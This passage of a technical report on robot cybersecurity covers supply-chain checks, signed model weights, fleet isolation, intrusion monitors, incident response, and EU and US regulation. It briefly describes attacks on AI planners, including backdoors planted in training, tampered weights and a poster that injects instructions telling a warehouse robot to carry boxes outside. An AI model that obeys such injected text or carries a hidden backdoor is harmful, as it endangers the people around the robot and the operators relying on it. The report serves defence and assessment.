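Most robots contain software from many suppliers. A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists every component and its version. When someone publishes a flaw in a component, the maker can use the inventory to quickly find the robots that need an update. Hookii's lawnmower contained a system component with a known flaw catalogued in 2021, and HOBOT's window cleaner had Bluetooth firmware from April 2022. An inventory would have made both easy to spot if someone at each company had read it.

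An inventory doesn't reveal tampering. The altered SROS2 package would have appeared in it under its usual name. To detect the change, the maker has to compare the package's hash with one from the original publisher.

Even that fails if an attacker gets into the publisher's own systems. Sakib and colleagues note that in 2019 Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, reported a break-in at its official build servers and replaced its signing key. A stronger check is for two separate teams to build the same source code and compare the results. This takes a lot of work, so a maker might reserve it for components that handle keys, updates or movement. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, 2023) lists 117 ways to attack open-source supply chains, so it would be unrealistic to defend equally against all of them.

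AI models need the same checks as other software. An attacker can change a model's weights without adding a program or causing unusual network traffic, and VicOne points out that the logs would look clean too. The maker should sign the weights, including any small add-ons, and the robot should check the signature each time it loads the model. At a gigabyte a second, checking a 6-gigabyte model takes six seconds. Linux can instead check each part of a file as the robot reads it, which avoids most of the wait.

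Surve and colleagues recommend signing safety-critical control settings as well. This would cover the stiffness setting Kp.

Signing a model's weights doesn't protect against backdoors introduced during training, and an intruder with root access could change the weights in memory after the robot checks the signature. If the model runs on a supplier's server, the robot can't check the weights.

### Measures, costs and remaining risks

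| Measure | Attack stopped | Cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated Bluetooth | Commands from strangers nearby | A button press during setup | Attacks through the owner's phone |
| A unique key in a security chip | Using one robot's key to reach others | A chip and an extra production step | Misuse of the key while an intruder controls the robot |
| Ownership checks in the cloud | Customers controlling other people's robots | A database lookup for each request | Stolen customer logins; misuse by the maker's staff |
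| Signed updates | False updates from outsiders | Kilobytes per update; protecting the signing key | A stolen signing key; a hostile maker |
| No debug services | Root access through leftover tools | Slower repairs | Flaws in services the robot needs |
| Input checks and memory-safe code | Root access through malformed data | Engineering time; about 6% more processor time in one test of Rust | Valid but harmful commands |
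| Least privilege | One hacked program taking over the computer | Engineering time | Anything the hacked program is allowed to do |
| Secure boot | Altered system software that survives a restart | Factory setup; less freedom for owners | Break-ins after the robot starts |
| SROS2 | Strangers reading or forging internal messages | Up to about twice the delay in 2018 tests; permission files to maintain | Hacked members, stolen keys and possibly replayed messages |
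| Component inventory and hash checks | Attacks through known flaws and altered packages | Continuous upkeep | Tampering at the original publisher |
| Signed model weights | Replacing or editing the model file | Seconds when the model loads | Backdoors from training; changes in memory |

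## Running a fleet: isolation, monitoring and recovery

Operators who buy finished robots can't sign the robots' updates or encrypt their internal messages, but they can limit what an attacker gains from a hacked robot because they control the building's network, doors and lifts, and the instructions to staff.

### Listing the fleet and cutting its connections

Securing a fleet starts with an inventory. For each robot, it should list the model, serial number, firmware version, radios, linked account, everyone who can log in, and how to stop the robot. It should also include the servers, phones, lifts and doors that exchange data with the robots, because an attacker may not need to attack a robot directly.

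CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* lists five flaws from 2022 in the server that controls the TUG, a hospital delivery robot made by Aethon. The worst, with a CVSS score of 9.8, let anyone who could reach the server take over the robots without logging in. According to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*, a researcher auditing a hospital noticed odd traffic that seemed to involve lift and door sensors, and traced it to a web portal with hospital maps and pictures and video from the robots. Aethon said nobody had exploited the flaws, according to IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022).

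Robots and their server belong on a separate network, behind a firewall and unreachable from the internet. CISA recommends this for control systems in general, but tells owners to analyse the effects first. A careless firewall rule could, for example, stop a robot from calling a lift. The operator can record a week of traffic, ask the maker what each outside address is for, and allow only the ones the robots need. To test the separation, the operator can then connect a laptop to the robot network and check that it can't open anything on the office network.

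A firewall can't block a built-in cellular modem, such as the one in Hookii's lawnmower. The operator should ask the maker whether the robot has one and, if so, whether the robot still works without the SIM card. If the modem has to stay on, the robot has a permanent outside connection and shouldn't enter sensitive rooms.

An attacker may also switch the robot to another network. Paganini reports that Laflamme's attack could make a Unitree G1 join a Wi-Fi hotspot that the attacker controls. A robot that disappears from its own network while it is still moving should therefore trigger an alarm.

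Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree's robots to use isolated Wi-Fi and turn Bluetooth off. But he also told IEEE Spectrum, in an article on the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's website, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which is little help to an ordinary operator. If the robots have no Bluetooth switch, the operator can at least charge them well away from public areas and keep the chargers apart, so that fewer robots are within Bluetooth range of one another.

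The operator should also limit where robots can go. A no-go zone in the robot's own software does little against an intruder who controls that software. A locked door works better, and so does a lift that rejects the robot's requests for certain floors.

### Updating and retiring robots

Makers have confirmed fixes for only about half of published robot flaws, so the inventory should have a column for open flaws. When an update arrives, the operator should install it on one robot and watch that robot for a few days before updating the others. Sabouri advises keeping offline copies of known-good firmware.

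A fleet update can require extra work at some sites. HIT Consultant (2022) reports that one major patch for Aethon's TUG robots required new firmware and an operating system update at some hospitals. Aethon also changed the firewalls at particular sites.

A retired robot can hold a lot of data about its former owner. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found more than 8.4 gigabytes of logs on the Hookii lawnmower, along with camera images and 456 megabytes of 3D mapping data that included the property's boundaries. Before selling a robot or returning it to a leasing company, the operator should remove it from its cloud account, cancel its network credentials, reset it, and check from a new account that the old maps are gone. A reset may leave recoverable data, so the operator should remove the storage from any robot leaving a sensitive site, even if that means destroying a circuit board.

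### Recognising abnormal traffic and movement

Robot traffic is often so regular that unusual activity stands out. One robot lawnmower sent its position every 30 seconds and its status every 5 seconds. A recorded session contained 8,472 packets averaging 67 bytes, so a sudden upload of 50 megabytes would be easy to spot.

Surve and colleagues cite studies that identified industrial robots' movements and reconstructed their workflows from patterns in encrypted traffic. An eavesdropper can use the same method to learn a patrol robot's routine.

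The operator can record a robot's usual routes, speeds, stops and working hours. Door logs and ceiling cameras are better sources for this than the robot's own reports, which an intruder can falsify.

#### Rules for ROS 2 programs

*Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024) describes a monitor that runs within the robot's software as an ordinary ROS 2 program. It lists the running programs and the topics each one publishes or listens to, every half second by default. It can also inspect the messages.

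An administrator writes the rules for RIPS, such as one that lets at most four programs receive camera images. When something breaks a rule, RIPS can switch the camera off, keep the robot out of a room or halt it. Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues had already tested reduced operating modes like these on a social robot in *Towards a robotic intrusion prevention system*.

The team tested RIPS on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, running each setting ten times. An unauthorised program received about 0.8 seconds of video before RIPS turned the camera off, or 0.18 seconds when RIPS checked ten times a second. When a hacked program sent the robot towards a forbidden area, RIPS reacted in 0.83 seconds on average. At top speed, the robot could travel 1.25 metres in that time.

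Monitoring everything is impractical. The robot had 213 topics, and subscribing to just one of them, from the depth camera, slowed the whole system. In a test with a malicious message, RIPS took 0.15 seconds to react when it watched one topic and an average of 3.8 seconds (median 1.1) when it watched nearly all. The paper says the robot would travel less than 3 metres in the worst case, but in 3.8 seconds it could travel 5.7 metres. The reported standard deviation of 23 seconds is impossible for ten positive times averaging 3.8 seconds, so one of the figures must be wrong.

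Soriano-Salvador and colleagues wrote each rule to match the attack they then carried out. The results therefore show how fast RIPS can react, but not how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack. RIPS also depends on correctly configured ROS 2 security, so most operators would need the maker's help to install it.

#### A camera that checks the robot's reports

An intruder can hide an industrial arm's real movement by replaying normal joint readings. To detect this, *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) uses an overhead camera that the arm's controller cannot access. Software outlines the arm in each image, estimates its six joint angles and compares them with the reported ones.

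The estimates were off by 2.1 degrees on average, which is nearly 2 centimetres at half a metre from the joint. The system still raised alarms for deviations of only 0.2 centimetres because it learns how the error normally varies during the task and detects departures from that pattern. Part of the signal may also have come from small timing differences between the replayed readings and the live movement, which would make the result less impressive.

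The test covered one arm repeating one assembly task, and the system needs recalibrating whenever the camera is moved. It suits a factory cell much better than a robot that often changes its route.

#### Timing that reveals an intermediary

In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, as it received 50 movement commands a second over Wi-Fi. In one attack, a computer between the controller and the robot replaced the commands, yet ordinary measures of network delay and lost messages barely changed.

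The defence adds a small random delay, drawn from a bell curve, to each command. An intermediary adds delays of its own, which distort the curve. The detector measures this distortion over the last 250 commands, or five seconds, with a statistic called kurtosis:

K = average of (delay − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (delay − mean)²]²

A bell curve gives a K of about 3, and the detector raises an alarm below 2.0 or above 4.5. The paper's description can't be quite right, because at 50 commands a second the normal gap is 20 milliseconds, and a random delay with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds would make about one gap in six negative. Anyone copying the method should measure what is normal on their own system.

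The method also requires changes to the controller and the robot. An operator can more easily use the team's simpler check, which detects when a network address suddenly belongs to a different device. It caught the attack in all 10 tests.

#### How many false alarms would staff see?

| System | Test conditions | Detection | False alarms per hour of normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPS | One TIAGo robot; three planned attacks | Average reaction of 0.15 to 3.8 seconds | Not reported |
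| Overhead camera | One arm, one task; four sizes of deviation | Alarms at every size, from 0.2 to 5 cm | About 540, from a threshold set at 0.5% of images and 30 images a second |
| Command timing | One TurtleBot3 | 20 of 20 attacks | About 36, if the one false alarm in 20 normal trials came from a single five-second window |

The hourly figures are extrapolations, and the one for command timing is based on a single false alarm. But they show why a detector with a low error rate in a paper can still be useless in a control room. Staff could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when most images in a full second look wrong, though they would then respond more slowly.

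Published detection rates can also depend on unrealistic data. Sabouri lists a 97.1% detection rate for one ROS 2 detector and warns that such results may not transfer to legged robots. *Securing Swarms* (2025) discusses a ROS 2 dataset in which 78% of the data comes from attacks. A detector that always raised the alarm would be right 78% of the time on that data, but it would be useless in a building where attacks are rare.

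An operator should run any detector silently for a month and count its alarms before letting it stop a robot.

### Responding to a hijacked robot

Office staff who suspect a hacked computer often unplug its network cable. With a robot, that can make things worse. When Gonzales and colleagues knocked their TurtleBot3 off the Wi-Fi, it veered away from its programmed path. The operator should find out in a rehearsal what each model does when it loses its connection, and staff should follow this order in a real incident:

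1. **Clear people away.** Nobody should try to hold the robot or stand where a legged one could fall.
2. **Stop it.** Someone presses the wired emergency stop if they can reach it safely. Otherwise, staff close the doors around the robot and keep people out until it stops or its battery runs down.
3. **Contain the attack.** Once the robot has stopped or is behind a closed door, staff disconnect it from the network. They also park other robots of the same model, which probably have the same flaw.
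4. **Preserve evidence.** Staff save the network, door and camera records before the systems overwrite them. If the emergency stop cuts power only to the motors, they leave the computer on for a specialist, because a restart erases its memory.
5. **Rebuild it.** The operator or maker reinstalls trusted software and replaces every password and key that the robot held.
6. **Decide whether it may return.**

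An intruder can make a robot hard to rebuild. IOActive's 2018 ransomware disabled the factory reset on two humanoids, and Andreas Makris warns that an intruder could secretly block new firmware on Unitree's robots. The version number on the screen is therefore poor evidence that an update worked. A technician should either install the software over a cable, from a file with a verified signature, or replace the computer.

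A compromised robot should return to service only when the operator knows how the intruder got in and has closed that route. It should also pass the emergency stop test again and work under supervision for a week while staff compare its network traffic with the old baseline. If nobody can find out how the intruder got in, the robot should stay out of areas where it could hurt someone.

CISA asks organisations to report suspected attacks so that it can compare them with other incidents, and the law may require a report as well.

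### When the maker's cloud is the suspect

Some of these steps are unreliable if the attack may have come through the maker's own service. A fresh download from the maker can no longer be trusted, and a maker's technician who logs in remotely to help could delete evidence. The operator should block all outside connections, copy the evidence before contacting the maker, and rebuild from an offline copy of the firmware that predates the suspicious activity.

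Even then, the culprit may be an outsider rather than the maker. Outsiders could also use the Unitree Go1's remote-access service. Axios reports that people who found its public web interface could see where Go1s were and watch live video from any that were online, all without logging in. A robot's owner would have had trouble telling these outsiders from the maker.

Blocking the cloud may also disable the app and will stop automatic updates. Before buying, the operator can find out what stops working by running a trial robot for a day without the internet. The operator can ask for each later update as a file, install it on one robot in a locked room and record that robot's traffic for several days. The operator should retire any robot that can't work without a suspect cloud.

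A robot maker may be slow to respond to security flaws rather than hostile, and its customers can press it to act. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* describes a flaw in Pudu's management service that let any logged-in user control any Pudu robot, including some that work in hospitals. By this account, Pudu ignored emails from the researcher, bobdahacker, until its biggest customers heard about the flaw.

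### An unpatched flaw and 40 hospital robots

Suppose a hospital has 40 wheeled delivery robots, and a researcher announces a flaw that lets anyone on the same network control them. The maker promises a patch in 30 days. Nobody is known to have used the flaw.

Each robot makes 30 deliveries a day. A porter needs 15 minutes per delivery and costs $30 an hour, so using porters in place of all the robots takes 300 hours and costs $9,000 a day. Like the other figures here, these are assumptions that a hospital should replace with its own.

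- **Withdraw them.** Porters make every delivery for 30 days.
- **Isolate them.** The robots stop for two days ($18,000) while engineers spend 48 hours at $100 an hour building a separate network ($4,800). The maker can then no longer help stuck robots remotely, so two extra staff do it for 28 days ($13,440).
- **Limit them.** The robots stay on the existing network but use only staff corridors. Porters take over half the deliveries ($4,500 a day), and three attendants stay close enough to stop a robot for 12 hours a day ($1,080).

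| Option | Cost over 30 days | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | $270,000 | Patients who need urgent deliveries; the control server, if it stays on |
| Isolate | $36,240 | Robots that someone had already hacked; anyone who gets onto the new network |
| Limit | $167,400 | Cameras, maps and other hospital computers; staff in the corridors |

Limiting the robots is the weakest choice when used alone. It costs more than four times as much as isolation and does nothing to stop an intruder from spying or from attacking other computers.

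Withdrawing robots from service is the safest option against hackers, but it can harm patients in another way. The American Hospital Association (AHA) notice *hospital pneumatic tube system cyber vulnerability announced* (2021) covers flaws in a tube system that more than 3,000 hospitals use to move medicine, blood and samples. An AHA adviser warned that losing such a system could delay treatment and require emergency staff to carry items by hand. A hospital that depends on robots would face the same problem if it withdrew them.

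Withdrawal also costs about $234,000 more than isolation. At $5 million per injury, as in the warehouse example, withdrawal is worth the extra money only if isolation leaves more than a 4.7% chance that an attacker injures someone that month. Nothing in the record of attacks suggests a chance that high, but a hospital may reasonably refuse to accept even a much smaller one.

The best plan here is to isolate the robots and add a few limits. Suppose the hospital keeps them out of the children's ward and stops them from carrying controlled drugs, which moves a tenth of the deliveries to porters. That adds $25,200 to the cost over the 28 days, for a total of $61,440. Isolation is cheaper than withdrawal unless the patch arrives within about two and a half days.

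If the attack works over Bluetooth instead, a separate network doesn't help, because a visitor in the waiting room may be within range. The hospital should then withdraw the robots that work in public areas and run the rest only where strangers can't get close. If someone has already used the flaw against another hospital, or if the robots' emergency stop failed its acceptance test, the hospital should keep all 40 parked until the patch arrives and works.

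## Judging a robot against security standards and product law

If a missing login would force a hospital to isolate 40 robots, the hospital would want to know before signing the contract. Few buyers can run every test themselves, so they rely on the maker's paperwork, such as a certificate or the CE mark that a robot needs for sale in the European Union.

The CE mark usually means that the maker declares the product meets EU law. In most cases, no authority or laboratory has to examine the robot first. The mark is also little evidence that a robot sold in December 2026 is protected against hackers, because the main duties in the two most relevant laws do not apply until later.

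| Instrument | Robots covered | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Nearly all connected robots | Usually the maker | Reporting duties apply; the rest start on 11 December 2027 |
| EU radio equipment rules | Wireless robots that connect to the internet | Usually the maker | Apply until 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most working robots, but not household appliances | The maker; an outside body for some machine-learning safety functions | Starts on 20 January 2027 |
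| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | The maker, the installer or a hired laboratory | Voluntary |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems and the firms that build or run them | Usually a hired certification body | Voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance | Nobody yet | In development |
| GB/T 45502-2025 | Service robots | The maker or a hired laboratory | Voluntary standard in China |

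The radio rules fill part of the gap for now. They require makers to protect networks and personal data, and the Commission will repeal them when the Cyber Resilience Act takes over, according to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025).

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), treats the maker's cloud service as part of the robot if the robot needs it to perform one of its functions. This rule would cover the services behind the DJI and Shark flaws. The CRA doesn't cover the maker's whole office network, or a cloud service that another company designed independently, so an AI planner running on a supplier's server may not be covered.

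Several of the CRA's duties bear directly on the control stack. The maker has to:

- sell the robot without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings
- block unauthorised access, for example with a login
- protect commands, programs and settings from changes the user hasn't authorised
- keep essential functions available, including after an incident
- list the software components, fix flaws without delay and distribute updates securely.

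On paper, this covers most of the 38 flaws that researchers found in the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner. But the duties are goals, and the maker's own risk assessment determines which ones apply. A maker that leaves one out has to justify the omission in its technical file and deal with the risk another way, such as by limiting the product to trusted environments or warning the user. Unitree could try to defend the open message system on its Go2 EDU this way. If a manual restricts a robot to trusted networks, buyers should assume that protecting the network is their job.

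The starting date also leaves a large gap. Wraneschitz (2026), in *Neue Cyberregeln für vernetzte Geräte*, confirmed on 1 December that the main duties apply to products newly placed on the market from 11 December 2027. Earlier products are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them, so a fleet delivered in November 2027 could work for ten years without having to comply. Buyers can close the gap by writing the CRA's duties into the contract, since the law expressly allows them to demand more than the legal minimum.

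#### Reporting attacks

One part of the CRA already applies, including to robots sold years ago. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports that a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw is being exploited, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

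The reports go through an online platform, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes on its page *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).

The reporting trigger is narrow because a researcher's demonstration doesn't count as active exploitation. For example, the Shark vacuum flaw probably wouldn't have required a report, because there is no public evidence that criminals used it. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a robot is secure.

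ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for firms with a turnover above €600 million. Small firms, including some robot start-ups, face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is about preventing injury, so a robot that leaks its camera images could still comply. It excludes household appliances, probably including robot vacuums, and machines specially designed for military or police use. A police version of the Vision 60 might therefore fall outside it.

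Two passages in its third annex deal with attacks. The first, "protection against corruption", requires the maker to identify the software and data that safety depends on and to protect them from accidental or intentional changes. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The machine must also record evidence of changes to its software or settings.

The second passage requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". After UniPwn, a maker would struggle to argue that a Bluetooth attack on a humanoid is unforeseeable. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, and a lost wireless connection must not create a hazard. These rules give a buyer good grounds to ask for the acceptance test with a hostile main computer. They suit legged robots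 less well in calling for particular attention to preventing moving parts and held objects from falling, since a humanoid that collapses when it loses power can hardly meet that requirement.

The EU Machinery Regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method. Haufe's *EU-Maschinenverordnung 2023/1230* (2023) suggests signed control software, authentication at each interface and protected change logs. That is a sensible reading, but an inspector can't reject a robot just because its maker chose another method that works.

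The machine has to keep a record of safety software versions and interventions for five years after each upload. The record's stated purpose is to let authorities check compliance, so an owner who wants to see it after an accident should have a right of access written into the purchase contract.

#### How the regulation treats AI

An outside body has to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A model that detects people and stops the robot might qualify, but the assessment would cover only that system, not the planner beside it. It is also unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

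In July 2026, the EU changed its rules for AI in machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machinery directly, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the amendment reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. In the meantime, makers may use standards written for the AI Act.

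Machinery is on the same schedule as other regulated products, because the European Union also moved the AI Act's own rules for AI in those products to that date. Because of the delay, a humanoid sold in 2027 won't have to meet detailed EU rules on attacks against its AI models.

The January 2027 starting date has not moved. On 30 October, Mittelstand Cafe's *Neue Maschinenverordnung* (2026) still gave the year as 2027. Another amendment could change how makers document compliance. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that talks on digital paperwork and common specifications were under way in March, so makers should check for a final text.

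### What the voluntary standards add

ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the industrial robot and one for the complete installation, including its tools and barriers. A certificate for the robot alone doesn't show that the installation meets the second part. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where an attack could affect safety. The standard doesn't cover consumer robots or service robots that the public can approach, so it is the wrong standard for a hospital's delivery robot.

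IEC 62443 is a family of standards, so the label "IEC 62443 certified" in a brochure is of little use to buyers unless it includes the part number. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops products, part 4-2 covers the security features of a component, and part 3-3 covers those of a complete system. A maker can hold a 4-1 certificate and still sell a robot that doesn't require a login.

The security level matters as much as the part of the standard. Level 1 is meant to stop accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 is meant to stop deliberate attacks by people with simple tools and few resources. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to stop skilled attackers, with level 4 covering those who have more resources. A warehouse operator worried about ordinary criminals might accept level 2, but an operator who expects attacks by foreign intelligence services should ask for level 3 or 4.

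ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial machines that need active control to stay upright, such as legged robots. Makers can't be certified to it until ISO publishes it, so some will offer an ISO 10218 certificate instead. The inspector should then ask what the assessor accepted as the robot's safe state, because a humanoid may fall when it loses power.

GB/T 45502-2025 sets general information security requirements for service robots in China. The "T" marks it as recommended, so makers can ignore it unless a contract or another rule requires it. A maker may cite the standard on a data sheet only because it believes its robot complies, so a buyer should ask for the full test report and check who did the testing.

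None of these documents can show that the maker itself won't misuse its access, which is a separate question for a country deciding which foreign robots to admit.

### Checking a connected humanoid with an AI planner

Suppose a maker delivers a humanoid robot to a European warehouse in January 2028. It has Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and a cloud account, and its planner runs on an AI supplier's server. Both EU laws apply by then, but the new AI requirements for machinery may not.

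Humanoids are not on the CRA's list of "important" products, so the maker can assess this robot itself. A home version might get stricter treatment if it mainly functions as a voice assistant or security camera, because both are on the list. Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body might have to assess the model that detects people.

The table shows which failures a competent and honest assessor should catch with each document. ISO 25785-1 can't yet catch any.

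| Failure | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation | ISO 10218:2025 | IEC 62443 product certificate | GB/T 45502-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key shared by all robots | Yes | If it could lead to injury | If it affects safety | At the higher levels | Probably; check the report |
| Unsigned updates | Yes | For software that safety depends on | If they affect safety | Yes, above level 1 | Probably; check the report |
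| Missing login | Yes | If it could lead to injury | If it affects safety | Yes | Probably; check the report |
| Prompt injection | Doubtful | Only if it causes dangerous movement | Only if a safety limit fails | No | Don't assume so |
| Model backdoor | Doubtful | Unlikely, even in a safety function | Unlikely | No | Don't assume so |

The first three failures are familiar from ordinary computers, and the CRA covers them well, though it never mentions a shared key by name. The safety documents cover them only partly. For example, a stranger who watches through the warehouse robot's camera without a login would break no rule in the Machinery Regulation, as long as they can't move the robot or disable its safety functions.

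It is less clear how the CRA applies to prompt injection. Its duty to protect commands from manipulation could cover a poster that tells the robot to carry boxes outside, but the law sets no test for this, and an assessor could instead decide that the planner worked as designed. The CRA's introduction mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks, but only for high-risk AI systems, and it is debatable whether a planner is one.

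A backdoor is worse, because an assessor can't reliably find its trigger by testing. The buyer of this humanoid should therefore assume the paperwork covers at most the first three rows, and test the AI models and the emergency stop separately.

### Self-declaration or outside testing?

Under self-declaration, the maker writes the technical file, arranges its own tests and takes legal responsibility for the result. National authorities can inspect the file later. The method is cheap and fast, but it depends on the honesty and skill of the maker, which has a financial interest in selling the robot.

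The CRA requires outside assessment for some products, such as firewalls. In the usual procedure, a notified body (a laboratory or firm that a government has approved for the job) examines the design documents and samples of critical parts, and can run its own tests. It also periodically audits how the maker handles flaws.

Outside testing is easiest to justify for simple mistakes, such as the weak phone check behind UniPwn, which any decent laboratory should catch. A laboratory is less certain to catch flaws that appear only when many robots share a cloud service. DJI's Romo had such a flaw despite its three security certifications.

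The cost of an outside assessment per robot depends mostly on how many robots the maker sells. An assumed fee of €100,000 adds €20 to each robot if the maker sells 5,000, but €2,000 if it sells 50. Updates are a bigger difficulty, because the maker has to get further approval for changes that may affect the robot's compliance, and this could delay an urgent fix. It is probably best for an outside assessor to check the parts that rarely change, such as the login system and the way the robot checks updates, and for the maker to be responsible for routine patches.

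The EU declaration of conformity, the document behind the CE mark, lists the laws and standards the maker claims to meet. A declaration that omits the CRA is therefore no evidence of compliance with it. If an outside assessor, called a notified body, took part, the declaration names it and identifies the certificate. The notified body may release its full report only with the maker's agreement, and a buyer of 200 robots should ask for the report. The buyer should also check that the robot runs the software version that was assessed, and look up when security support ends.

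Voluntary certification may become a middle route. Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) reports that in January the Commission proposed voluntary schemes that companies could use to show compliance with EU law.

### Makers' objections on cost and speed

Machine makers wanted the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules to start later. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups complained that the rules were unclear and that the standards would not arrive until late 2026, weeks before the January 2027 deadline. They also feared paying for compliance twice, first for the machinery rules and then for the Cyber Resilience Act in December 2027, and asked for the December date for both. IBF Solutions reports that they wanted at least 24 more months for the rules on AI, counted from when the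 Commission finishes clarifying them.

The ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, strongly opposed both requests. According to *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*, by the construction equipment industry group CECE, a few member states and a consumer association also opposed aligning the cybersecurity dates, and the Commission made no commitment.

The makers are right that a company can't redesign a robot in the few weeks between a new standard and the deadline, and small firms have the fewest engineers to spare. But the regulation dates from June 2023, and makers didn't need a new standard to know that a robot should check who is sending it commands. A delay of nearly eleven months would also have put more robots with weak protection into workplaces for their whole working lives, because machines lawfully sold under the old rules don't have to meet the new ones later.

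Meeting the CRA can help a maker satisfy the Machinery Regulation, but the maker has to demonstrate that the requirements overlap. A maker that builds to the CRA's requirements from the start should avoid a second redesign, though it will still have two sets of paperwork.

Objections to the CRA focus on its reporting deadlines. Ilkka Turunen of the software firm Sonatype told ITPro that the average software supply chain has more than 180 outside components. Turunen said companies that have to work out by hand which products contain a faulty component will find the deadlines "nearly impossible to meet".

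Makers can keep a component inventory to help them meet the reporting deadlines, and the CRA will require one anyway. But that requirement starts 15 months after the reporting duty, so a maker that does only what the law requires will at first face the deadlines without the inventory it needs to meet them. The early warning is less demanding than critics suggest, since the fuller notification isn't due until 72 hours and the final report is due later still.

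The European Commission's guidance offers smaller firms 67 worked examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*), but it came out less than seven weeks before reporting began. A German appeal from November, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), calls for a slimmer CRA for medium-sized companies. Lighter paperwork for them would be reasonable, but weaker logins and update checks would not, because an attacker can do as much damage with a small company's robot as with a large one's.

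## Deciding which foreign robots a country admits

EU product law applies the same rules to a robot wherever it was built. On 28 July 2026, the United States instead barred new models of most mobile robots produced abroad, whether or not anyone had found a flaw in them.

### How a security finding became a ban

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import, advertise or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't receive new authorisation. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 requires the FCC to list whatever the national security agencies determine poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC can't add anything on its own initiative (FCC, 2026).

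On 27 July, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination on robots. The next day, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. The FCC's notice repeats the agencies' reasons and adds no findings about particular robots, so any assessment of the decision has to examine the agencies' determination.

This entry covers a type of product based on where it is made, whereas older entries on the list name companies, such as Huawei. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, notes that the government had already listed foreign-made drones and consumer routers this way in the previous eight months. The government listed power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, on the same day as robots.

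### Which robots the ban covers

Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* gives the full definition. A robot is covered if it:

- moves on the ground
- works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or its own sensors
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- has a network link of at least 200 kilobits per second
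- runs on software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote control. AI model weights count as software.

The definition excludes connected cars, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots.

Any ordinary Wi-Fi connection exceeds the ban's network speed threshold. A robot with a link below the threshold would escape the ban, but an attacker could still steer it, because sending fifty 100-byte movement commands a second takes only 40 kilobits per second.

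The government probably meant to include household vacuums in the FCC's robot ban, because the determination cites a flaw in home robots as evidence and Sidley concludes that consumer devices were intended targets. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggested that the government may have included them by accident.

#### The 65% test

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it passes a test borrowed from the rules for government purchasing. The maker has to manufacture it in the United States, and American components have to make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. (One law firm's summary gives 70%, but the regulation that Sidley cites says 75%.)

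Suppose a company assembles a humanoid in Ohio from $20,000 of parts: $9,000 from the United States, $5,000 from Japan and South Korea, and $6,000 from China. The American share is 45%, so the robot counts as foreign-produced. Replacing every Chinese part with a Japanese one wouldn't change that, because parts from allies don't count as American. The company would need to use more than $13,000 of American parts, or more than $15,000 starting in 2029.

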